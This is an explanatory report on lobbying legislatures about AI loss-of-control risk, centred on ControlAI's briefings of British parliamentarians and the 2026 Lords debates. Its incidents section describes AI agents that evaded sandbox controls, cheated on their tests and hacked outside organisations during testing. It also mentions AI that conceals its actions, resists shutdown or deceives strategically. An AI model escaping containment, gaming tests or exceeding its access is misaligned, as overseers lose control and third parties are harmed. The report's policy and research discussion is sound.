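# Lobbying national legislatures on advanced AI risk and loss of control

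## What loss of control means and how legislatures are lobbied

Lobbying on advanced AI risk is the attempt to persuade lawmakers that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems and that the law should prevent it. It grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Campaign groups, scientists and AI companies take part, mostly in London and Washington and on a smaller scale in Ottawa and Canberra. The debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some lobbyists want an outright ban on the most powerful future systems. Others want testing, licensing or reporting rules, and much of the industry's lobbying is over which government should write them.

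### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. This definition closely follows *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what safety researchers should work on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, sets a slightly different threshold, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Both definitions depend on whether control can be regained, so an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) that deletes the wrong files or gives a false account of its work has only malfunctioned if someone can still stop it and repair the damage.

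Control can be lost actively or passively. In the active case, an AI system works against its overseers, for instance by concealing its actions or resisting shutdown. In the passive case, competitive pressure or trust leads people to hand over so many decisions that nobody can supervise them any longer. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, draws a similar line between adversarial and accidental loss. The distinction matters for law because he proposes a different response to each. He wants governments to prepare a series of escalating measures against a system that resists control, and automatic cut-outs, like the trading halts on a stock exchange, where many systems interact too fast for people to follow.

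There is no settled definition, and the differences are large enough to change what a bill would cover. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found disagreement over whether the system must be more intelligent than people and over whether the loss must be permanent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote, covers the risk that humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no mention of permanence. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes wider still and includes a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Stix and her co-authors propose three degrees instead:

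- deviation, which causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through AI far less capable than they are, and this has long been possible. The definition captures the worry about dependence on machines rather well, but it is so broad that it is hard to see what a legislature could prohibit under it.

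Misuse differs from loss of control because the system does what its user wants, as when a criminal uses a model to write scam emails or a state uses one to plan a cyberattack. Bengio and colleagues accordingly put malicious use in one category and loss of control in another, under malfunctions. The two can overlap, since somebody could deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight. Lawmakers can address misuse through rules on users and their access to models, but rules against loss of control have to apply to the developer, often before a product exists.

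Nearly every briefing and bill also uses the terms "superintelligence" and "recursive self-improvement". Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, although each bill that would ban it has its own definition. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human involvement. Campaigners argue that this could lead to superintelligence faster than any regulator could respond. But banning superintelligence would not necessarily prevent loss of control, which does not logically require superintelligence.

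### Why experts disagree about the likelihood

According to Bengio and colleagues, experts disagree about loss of control because they have different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, whether the systems will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

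Experiments have not settled the argument over loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that a dangerous system might need, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself to new machines. Its overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence was broadest for strategic deception, while the two studies of self-replication pointed in opposite directions. No study scored well on external validity, meaning whether behaviour in an artificial test would carry over to real use.

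Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which itself lobbies for limits on AI, so readers might suspect bias, although the conclusion is modest for an author with that affiliation. The team concede that their selection probably favoured studies with striking positive results. A more serious limitation is that they covered systems only up to mid-2025, and the events that lawmakers now talk about came a year later.

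### The 2026 incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

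OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The company acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. No person had directed them to. The company traced the behaviour largely to agents trying to cheat on their assigned test and called the incident a "warning shot". It had also missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

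Other developers then came forward, some of them late. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. It later disclosed a fourth case, and Meta also reported one. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been among the last big developers that had not disclosed an incident. In September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google argued that it had no need to announce anything because the model had mistaken the sites for part of the exercise and stopped before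 doing further damage.

Lawmakers often cite these cases, and the differences between them are easy to miss. OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq (2026). Google's models also had access that the test should not have given them, and Meta said that its case involved no escape from a secure environment.

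Whether any of these incidents was a loss of control depends on the definition. They fall short of the international report's threshold because the companies regained control. On Apollo Research's three-degree scale, even the Hugging Face breach looks like a deviation. The breach would easily qualify as loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal wording.

The breach has made part of the international report out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the relevant abilities had appeared in rudimentary form in laboratory settings, and that agents could not keep up the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require. By July OpenAI's agents had worked for days against another company's live systems. This is far from a system nobody can stop, but it weakens the argument that such behaviour appears only in contrived experiments.

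### The routes into a legislature

Direct lobbying is contact with lawmakers or their staff to influence what lawmakers say, propose or vote for. Grassroots lobbying gets members of the public to contact their own representatives. Direct lobbying on a new subject usually starts with a private briefing, in which the lobbyist meets a lawmaker, or more often an aide, explains the problem and leaves a short paper behind. The briefing doesn't commit the lawmaker to anything, and the public may never learn that it took place.

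The next request is for a public statement, which a member can make by signing a joint declaration, writing an article or mentioning the risk in a speech. This changes no law, but it lets campaigners cite that member's support when they meet other members.

Committees are a more formal way to reach legislators. In Britain, a select committee that starts an inquiry usually invites written evidence from anyone, then chooses witnesses to question in public. The government normally replies to the committee's report within two months. Australian and Canadian committees also take written submissions. In the US Congress, the committee's leadership picks most of the witnesses for a hearing and the minority party picks some, so an outsider who wants to testify needs a sponsor on the committee or its staff.

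Parliamentary questions and debates force a minister to put a position on the record. A member of the British Parliament can table a written question drafted by a lobbyist, and even a bland reply shows where the government stands. Ministers don't sit in the US Congress, so its members write to agencies and send witnesses further questions after a hearing.

An amendment attaches the request to a bill already before the legislature. Any member of the House of Lords may table one, and peers often do so to get a reply from the minister, then withdraw it without a vote. Amendments have proposed emergency powers to switch off AI systems, but the government rejected them, as Mondaq reported. In Washington, lobbyists favour the annual defence authorisation bill because Congress almost always passes it.

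A lobbyist can also seek a bill devoted to the subject, and sometimes supplies the text, as the campaign group ControlAI did for a British bill against superintelligence in September 2026. Introducing a bill is far easier than passing it. In Britain it will usually be a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by a member who is not a minister, and such bills rarely become law. Most bills in Congress die in committee. Campaigners do not always take these routes in order, since they may seek a bill with no prospect of passing mainly to get a debate and some press coverage.

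### What disclosure rules reveal

Britain requires lobbyists to disclose very little. The Transparency of Lobbying Act of 2014 created a register for consultant lobbyists, people who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. They must name their clients every quarter but don't have to disclose the subject or the fee. The act covers neither staff who lobby for their own employer nor contact with ordinary members of either House, so a campaign group could brief every backbencher in the Commons without registering.

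Other British records provide a little more information. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a few words on the topic. Members of Parliament must register gifts, donations and outside earnings above set thresholds, but a briefing with only light refreshments falls below these.

American rules reveal much more about money. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms and organisations with lobbyists on staff must register once their work passes thresholds of time and spending. The lobbying disclosure filing, which they submit every quarter, names:

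- the client and the individual lobbyists;
- the issues, often with bill numbers;
- the chambers and agencies they contacted;
- the total sum, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

Gaps in the act's disclosure rules still matter for AI. Lobbyists need not disclose which member or aide they met, or whether their client supported or opposed a bill. Each filing gives one total for all issues, so if a company lobbies on tax, privacy and AI in the same quarter, nobody can work out the AI share. The act does not count committee testimony or appeals to the public as lobbying contacts. In Canada, by contrast, registered lobbyists must file monthly reports naming the officials, including members of Parliament, with whom they held arranged conversations.

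As a result, evidence of private briefings in Britain comes mostly from the people who gave them. A public statement or a tabled amendment confirms that a member took up the subject, but it seldom shows why.

### Who lobbies

Specialist safety groups are non-profit organisations whose main purpose is to reduce extreme risks from AI. They are newcomers compared with the companies and the older civil society organisations, and they usually ask for more drastic measures.

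| Kind of actor | Examples | Usual request |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist safety groups | ControlAI, Future of Life Institute, PauseAI | A ban or moratorium on superintelligence, or mandatory testing and licensing of frontier AI |
| AI companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | One national set of rules in place of differing state laws; they disagree on how strict it should be |
| Researchers and former employees | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo | Independent evaluation, more safety research, protection for whistleblowers |
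| Wider civil society | Ada Lovelace Institute, Common Sense Media, the US trade union federation AFL-CIO | Protection of children, consumers and workers from harms that AI causes now |

The categories overlap. Researchers advise the campaign groups, and some former employees have founded their own.

### Four frames

A frame is the way a speaker presents a risk, including the causes, comparisons and remedies the speaker offers. In the extinction frame, AI systems more capable than people escape control, and humanity dies out or loses any say in its future. Speakers compare the danger with nuclear war or a pandemic and ask for a prohibition or a treaty. They can use this frame to explain why ordinary product regulation would not be enough, but they are also asking politicians to act on a forecast that serious experts reject.

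The national security frame presents an uncontrolled AI system as a threat to the state, alongside hostile governments and terrorists. It leads to monitoring, testing by government specialists and emergency powers, and it suits lawmakers who would be embarrassed to talk about extinction. But opponents of regulation also appeal to national security. When President Trump rejected limits on AI in September 2026, he said he was worried that the United States would lose its lead over China, according to ETV Bharat.

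Since July 2026 lobbyists have been able to argue from recent incidents. They can point to a failure that a company has already admitted, compare it to an industrial accident, and call for compulsory reporting, outside inspection and liability. Lawmakers can follow this argument without a theory of superintelligence. The danger is that lobbyists will exaggerate. Stix and colleagues warned in 2025 that calling lesser failures loss of control would amount to "crying wolf" and would increase scepticism about actual loss of control.

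The fourth frame presents AI as a product that harms consumers and a technology that displaces workers. Advocates who use it compare AI to unsafe cars or social media, and propose consumer law, liability and labour protection as remedies. One estimate in the international report is that around 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies involve tasks that AI could affect. Research in the United States and Denmark found no link between exposure to AI and overall employment, but several other studies found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. This frame brings unions and children's charities into the coalition, though a law that addresses their concerns may still allow a developer to build a system that nobody can switch off.

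## ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians

ControlAI, an AI safety group, began lobbying British parliamentarians in late 2024. It reports that it has briefed more than 150 of them, including members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Most of the evidence for this work comes from the unusually detailed figures that ControlAI publishes.

### The organisation and its money

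Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023. He had previously worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. By the middle of 2024 the group had run three campaigns, including one against deepfakes. Its leaders then narrowed its work to the risk of human extinction from artificial superintelligence (ASI). Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that people who only vaguely dislike or fear AI will settle for half-measures. They count it as a failure if ControlAI's staff spend time promoting concern about job losses or autonomous weapons.

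According to ControlAI's *About Us*, the group is a private company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States. American law allows this kind of non-profit to lobby without limit and keep its donors' names private. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among ControlAI's backers. The German Bundestag's lobby register also lists ControlAI's American arm, with donations as the arm's main source of funds in 2025.

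*$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, an April 2026 appeal to large donors by Miotti and his co-authors, puts the chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence at about 10 per cent with a budget of $50 million a year and about 30 per cent with $500 million. According to a footnote, the probabilities came "mostly by gut feeling". One reader complained in the online discussion that nothing explained why the second figure was 30 per cent rather than 3 or 0.3. The British results are ControlAI's main evidence in the appeal, so it has a financial reason to present them favourably.

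### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's strategy has two steps, which it sets out in ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*. The first is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform everyone with a part in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a position on those policies. The policies include:

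- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence;
- a prohibition on dangerous capabilities, such as automated AI research and hacking;
- a duty on companies to show, before they run a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities;
- licences for advanced AI development.

Anyone may carry out the plan without ControlAI's permission. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* criticises other plans for preventing superintelligence as partial, secretive, slow and undemocratic.

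The plan depends on Miotti and colleagues' view that ignorance is the main reason governments have not acted. They say that most of the lawmakers they meet have never heard anyone explain the extinction risk, and that one honest conversation is often enough to win them over. A critic in the *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* discussion rejected the plan on grounds of "mistake vs conflict theory", the distinction between blaming bad policy on errors that information can correct and blaming it on opposing interests.

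Miotti and his co-authors argue that almost nobody has an interest in risking extinction, because it would kill everybody, so campaigners don't need the enormous budgets that other political fights require. But this argument works only with people who already accept that the danger is large. A company that expects to keep its systems under control, or fears that a rival will build superintelligence first, could understand the argument and still lobby against a ban. Backbenchers seldom have such a stake, which may be why the method suits them.

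### The method, step by step

ControlAI's advisers take each parliamentarian through five stages, which they compare to a sales funnel. The first is cold contact. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the British work, had no connections in Parliament when she began, so the team wrote to as many members as possible to ask for a meeting.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports holding more than 150 meetings herself between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductory briefings and the rest were follow-ups. She spoke directly to the parliamentarian in 126 of the introductory briefings and only to staff in the other 14. MPs accounted for about 59 of the 140 (42 per cent), peers for about 49 (35 per cent) and members of the devolved legislatures for about 31 (22 per cent).

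Many of her listeners have been surprised to hear that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to. She then explains that even leading experts do not know how to prevent this behaviour, and asks what it would mean in a far more capable system. An MP's office often has only two to five staff, who can't spend much time on technical papers, so an adviser who explains the subject in person has an advantage over one who publishes a report.

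At the end of the briefing, the adviser asks the parliamentarian to sign a prepared statement. ControlAI can track the number of signatures, and each one makes the next parliamentarian a little less nervous about signing. Miotti and colleagues say that even a new graduate can take charge of this number and try to raise it.

After a member signs, ControlAI asks them to make a public statement in their own words. It counts speeches in a legislature, articles and interviews with major outlets if they follow a ControlAI briefing and explicitly mention extinction from AI or preventing superintelligence. By April 2026 it had counted 21, though the briefings didn't necessarily cause them.

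Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who signed the prepared text, went well beyond it in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, where he urged Britain to seek an international agreement to pause such work. He cited the head of MI5, the government's AI Security Institute and the warnings of AI companies, presenting superintelligence as both an extinction risk and a national security risk.

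The last stage is parliamentary action. ControlAI takes some credit for two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, an amendment on emergency shutdown powers in March, and its own bill against superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September, according to Mondaq. Sobel had also signed the statement.

### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They did so in a one-sentence declaration published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The *Campaign Statement* contrasts specialised AI, which helps growth, science and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise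 of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

The statement does not call for a ban, name a bill, set a date or specify what the regulation should require. Labour made the promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the party to keep it. An opposition member could sign to embarrass the government over the delay.

ControlAI itself wants much more. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti wrote in September 2026 that slowing development would do nothing about the danger and that only a worldwide prohibition could prevent it. García Martínez says her team moved gradually towards asking for prohibition, discussing it more directly as members came to understand the subject.

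ControlAI had published its wish for a ban in the Direct Institutional Plan, where any member's aide could have found it, which weakens any charge of bait and switch. The bigger problem is using the list as evidence of support for banning superintelligence, because a signature shows only that a parliamentarian supports some form of binding regulation and was willing to be associated with the word "extinction".

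Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, and that the government declined. This later appeal gives a better idea of how many members would go further than the milder statement. Seventy is many compared with the 93 Westminster members who had signed that statement by May, although the AI companies' security incidents happened over the summer, between the statement and the appeal.

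### Checking the figures

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two Houses. These totals come from ControlAI through lgonza, who wrote an assessment of the campaign with another member of the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network that collaborates with ControlAI. The total is credible because a version of ControlAI's public list from the same month names about 120 people, including 32 members of devolved legislatures.

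The list is also politically broad. It includes the former Conservative AI minister Viscount Camrose, the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, and members of the Scottish National Party, Plaid Cymru and the Greens.

Devolved members cannot vote at Westminster, which would have to pass the regulation that the statement requests. Twenty-five of the 32 sat in the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, which were due to hold elections on 7 May, two days after the count, so the total of 125 probably included people who would soon be out of office.

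ControlAI's sources disagree on when the campaign started. García Martínez writes that briefings and requests for signatures began in September 2024, but that systematic briefing began in November. Lgonza and the co-author date the cold outreach from December. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) also counts results from that month. The dates may refer to different things, such as a first trial and a full launch. The campaign gained an average of 7.4 signatories a month if it began in December 2024, and 6.3 if it began in September.

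Lgonza and the co-author report that about 48.5 per cent of the parliamentarians who had a meeting, and were not already supporters, signed afterwards. The share in the early pilot was "more than one in three", so it seems that either the advisers became more persuasive or their later listeners were easier to persuade. The rate covers only people who accepted a meeting about AI and extinction, who are probably more open to the argument than those who ignored the invitation.

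The conversion rate also does not explain many of the signatures. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May. Even if all of them had been first meetings with non-supporters, a rate of 48.5 per cent would have produced only about 80 of the 125 signatures. The other 45 or so parliamentarians must have signed without a meeting or before theirs began. ControlAI attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to constituents' emails alone, so the rest of the 45 presumably came through colleagues or in reply to a written request.

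### What the advisers say they learned

Before the launch, García Martínez showed the statement to several staffers and MPs, who all told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She found this discouraging and sometimes believed them, but her team kept the word. She concludes from the result that campaigners should not abandon a central message because a handful of people dislike it, though they can change minor points on less evidence.

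The staffers' prediction was wrong. It is still unclear whether the word reduces the number of signatures ControlAI gets, since about half of the people it briefed did not sign and nobody has tested a milder text on a similar group. ControlAI would probably not want that test, because a list of members who support AI regulation in general would be of little use to it.

García Martínez says the first few supporters were the hardest to get, because they had nobody else's example to point to. The number then grew steadily from about 10 to between 40 and 50. After that, she says, existing supporters introduced colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and growth became "non-linear".

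The published totals show roughly steady growth, without such an acceleration. The pilot produced more than 20 supporters in under three months, or about seven a month. ControlAI (2025) announced Lord Goldsmith as the 90th on 11 November 2025, an average of about eight a month from December 2024. Over the following six months the campaign added 35, or about six a month. There were short bursts, including five new names in less than a week that November. She may well be right that each signature took less work by then, particularly as the team had started to spend time on debates and amendments.

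García Martínez learned a third lesson when an MP interrupted her explanation to ask what to do about the problem, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She now mentions possible next steps earlier in the conversation. The MP's question also points to a weakness in a plan that treats lack of awareness as the main obstacle. A backbencher cannot negotiate a treaty, so ControlAI has had to supply questions, amendments and eventually a bill.

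She expected Conservative and Labour members to react differently but found that party made little difference. Their reactions depended more on whether they had a background in computing, an interest in environmental problems or a child working in technology. She advises campaigners to give everybody the same message, because members discuss what they are told with each other. She also acknowledges that outside events helped, because sexualised deepfakes had made members doubt that existing law was adequate and the speed of AI development had made the subject feel immediate.

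### The comparison with eight other campaigns

Lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient. The eight were:

- Zero Hour, which seeks support for the Climate and Nature Bill;
- the People's Pledge, for a referendum on membership of the European Union;
- the Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, for a climate change law;
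- the Conservative Environment Network, a caucus of Conservative politicians;
- the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, made up of Conservative MPs opposed to net zero policies;
- the Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge for local councillors;
- Greenpeace's Climate Vote, which collected pledges from voters;
- Results UK, a charity concerned with international development.

lgonza and the co-author consider Zero Hour the closest match, as a small organisation that asks individual parliamentarians to back a position in public. It had persuaded 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years. The table gives monthly rates for the three campaigns most like ControlAI's, calculated from their figures. They describe December 2024 to 5 May 2026 as sixteen months, but it is about seventeen, which lowers ControlAI's rate slightly. "Parliamentary staff" means the full-time equivalent number of people working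 directly on parliamentarians.

| Campaign | Signatories | Months | Parliamentary staff | Signatories per month | Per staff member per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 17 | about 3 | 7.4 | 2.5 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 66 | about 1–2 | 3.7 | 1.9–3.7 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | about 3–5 | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 42 | about 10–20 | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 |

ControlAI recruited parliamentarians about twice as fast as Zero Hour. Zero Hour's total does not include members of the devolved legislatures. Without them, ControlAI recruited 5.5 a month, about one and a half times Zero Hour's rate.

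The claim about efficiency is weaker. Lgonza and the co-author write that ControlAI won more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour, but their staffing estimate is also consistent with the opposite. Zero Hour won more per staff member if it had fewer than about one and a half parliamentary staff. Neither figure includes the work of volunteers and constituents, on whom Zero Hour relies heavily.

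The periods are also hard to compare. A campaign usually recruits the most sympathetic members first, so ControlAI's recruitment in its opening months should look faster than Zero Hour's average over five and a half years. Comparing the first seventeen months of each campaign would be fairer.

The Big Ask's rate, by contrast, is understated, because the 42 months run to the passage of the Climate Change Act. Its 412 signatures were on an early day motion, a formal statement that MPs can sign but almost never debate, and which lapses at the end of a parliamentary session. If the MPs signed in the session that began in May 2005, which lasted about eighteen months, the true rate was around 23 a month, three times ControlAI's.

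Both authors declare a conflict of interest. They belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They also relied on ControlAI for data about its campaign, and they conclude that donors should give it more money. This doesn't make the figures false, but the authors made several subjective judgements, such as how difficult each request was, and these tended to favour ControlAI.

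Their choice of campaigns is one of these judgements. They picked the eight for variety and describe all of them as well known and relatively successful. But half of the campaigns were not mainly gathering parliamentary signatures. Greenpeace sought support from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign sought it from councillors, Results UK built up memberships of parliamentary groups over 40 years, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group was a set of MPs writing open letters. It isn't very informative that ControlAI gathered signatures faster than these four did.

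Lgonza and the co-author also say that ControlAI had none of six advantages that other campaigns enjoyed, such as founders with political connections, famous early supporters or existing public sympathy. ControlAI did start without contacts, but by late 2024 the heads of the leading AI companies had already signed a warning about extinction, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the governing party had promised regulation. ControlAI's statement relies on two of these three. The novelty of the subject probably helped as well as hurt, because the parties had no fixed position on superintelligence and parliamentarians could sign without defying them. By contrast, 81 Conservative MPs had to rebel against their whips to vote for a European referendum.

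ControlAI and Zero Hour also ask for different commitments. Lgonza and the co-author rate both requests as "high", but they also say that the most demanding requests are those to support specific legislation in public. Zero Hour's supporters do that, whereas ControlAI's statement doesn't mention any specific legislation. Supporting the statement is a bigger commitment for a member than supporting an early day motion or joining a caucus, mainly because it includes the word "extinction", but the request seems closer to moderate than high.

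The paper acknowledges that collecting signatures is not the same as changing policy. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act, and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum that changed the constitution. The paper also acknowledges that there is no way to know how many members would have reached the same view without a briefing. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that three advisers with no contacts recruited parliamentarians at a pace similar to that of some well-known campaigns.

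### Industry's access to ministers

AI companies had far more contact with the government than ControlAI did. lgonza and their co-author used departments' published records to count ministers' meetings on AI from October 2024 to December 2025. They found at least 530 with the industry or its supporters and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of the industry meetings, or nearly five a week. Twelve AI organisations had also hired outside lobbying firms, with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon using three each.

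They report that industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1 across 350 meetings at that department, which implies about 36 meetings with non-industry voices. Elsewhere they compare 37 meetings for Google and its subsidiary DeepMind with 28 for all non-industry voices. The two non-industry totals don't match, but both are lower than Google's.

Comparing 530 meetings with 1 exaggerates the imbalance, as the authors partly acknowledge. The first number covers more than 50 organisations, an average of at most about ten meetings each, while the second covers one small group. Companies concentrate on ministers and senior officials, while ControlAI chose backbenchers and peers. How often the industry meets the people ControlAI briefs is unknown. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to meet technology companies. Departments describe each topic in only a few words, so a conversation about investment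 in data centres can count the same as one about safety rules.

The counts still show who had regular access to the people who decide whether a government bill goes ahead. ControlAI has tried to reach them too, briefing the prime minister's office and giving it a full draft bill written with the help of parliamentary lawyers. But it then had to look for a backbencher to introduce a bill.

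## British bills, amendments and inquiries on superintelligence

In 2026, peers debated a moratorium on superintelligence, and backbench MPs proposed an emergency shutdown power and then a ban. Ministers at first declined to discuss legislation. By the end of the year they were seeking their own powers over AI developers, but they never accepted the ban.

In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the British government's technology department, replied to a written question about powers over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. She said that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence, that its possibility "must be taken seriously", and that existing rules already applied to AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

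### The Lords debates of January 2026

The House of Lords held two short debates on the subject in January. A peer opens such a debate by asking what the government plans to do, others speak for a few minutes each, and a minister replies, but there is no vote.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the debate on 8 January with a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, about AI systems that might evade human oversight. Fairfax wanted ministers to acknowledge the extinction threat publicly, stop anyone developing superintelligence in Britain, and push for an international ban (official record on Parallel Parliament, 2026). He thought there might be only five years left to do this. He thanked ControlAI for its help with the speech, as Lord Hunt of Kings Heath would three weeks later.

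Other peers raised different dangers. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher (a member with no party), was worried about dependence. That week the Ministry of Defence had given the American software company Palantir a £240 million contract, and she argued that a state has no sovereignty if it can't inspect the systems it relies on or stop using them. Such dependence is a form of passive loss of control. Baroness Bennett, a Green, was sceptical that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence and talked mostly about power cuts and bad data.

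Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, was more interested in the supply chain. Governments can monitor it because advanced AI needs chips that manufacturers can make only with scarce lithography machines, and companies install those chips in huge data centres. He asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. In a reply recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), the minister cited up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced systems controllable. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would distribute the money.

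On 29 January Hunt asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium. In that debate, also on Parallel Parliament, he cited the nuclear agreement of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention in reply to people who thought the times too hostile for a treaty. He also repeated a comparison that Baroness Harding had made earlier that week. In the 1980s the Warnock committee on human fertilisation proposed that scientists should not experiment on embryos beyond 14 days, when they could keep them alive for only two days. Britain settled the moral question before the technology arrived, and Harding thought this later helped British research.

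Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, preferred the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He wrongly said that every country had signed it within two years, when universal ratification took until 2009. It was also easier to accept, because chemical companies could sell substitutes for the gases they gave up.

Ten members spoke before the minister, and about half of them supported a moratorium or a ban. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was in the White House. She wanted companies to report what they were doing with AI and submit to audits. Lord Patel, a crossbencher, said moratoriums would not work. He said Britain should cooperate with countries that had already started to regulate, so that research on proteins and energy could continue.

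Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He also complained, in effect, that the debate confused narrow AI with general AI. Narrow AI is already superhuman at some tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, which Google DeepMind's AlphaFold does, while general AI was still on the lowest of five levels in a scale DeepMind had published. Instead of a ban, he asked ministers to consult on requiring companies to let the AI Security Institute test their models, which they were doing voluntarily.

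Lord Markham, another Conservative, made the fullest case against a moratorium. He said North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though making them requires uranium enrichment and large facilities that other states can observe. He thought superintelligence would be cheaper to build and easier to hide, and that whoever built it first would probably win everything, so a one-sided moratorium would help North Korea or al-Qaeda.

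Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, so Markham was partly answering a proposal Hunt had not made. Markham's claim about cost also conflicts with Goldsmith's point about chips and data centres. For now Goldsmith is closer to the truth, because the leading developers train their models in enormous facilities that are hard to hide. Markham's argument would be stronger with China in place of al-Qaeda. It would also be stronger if training became cheap enough to do in secret, although almost any form of control would then fail.

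Lloyd, replying for the government, said existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI at the point of use. She said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and that she could not speculate about legislation. She did not say whether the government favoured a moratorium. Clement-Jones had already objected that regulating use cannot work once a system is beyond anyone's control. His objection seems right, since the danger would arise at the developer.

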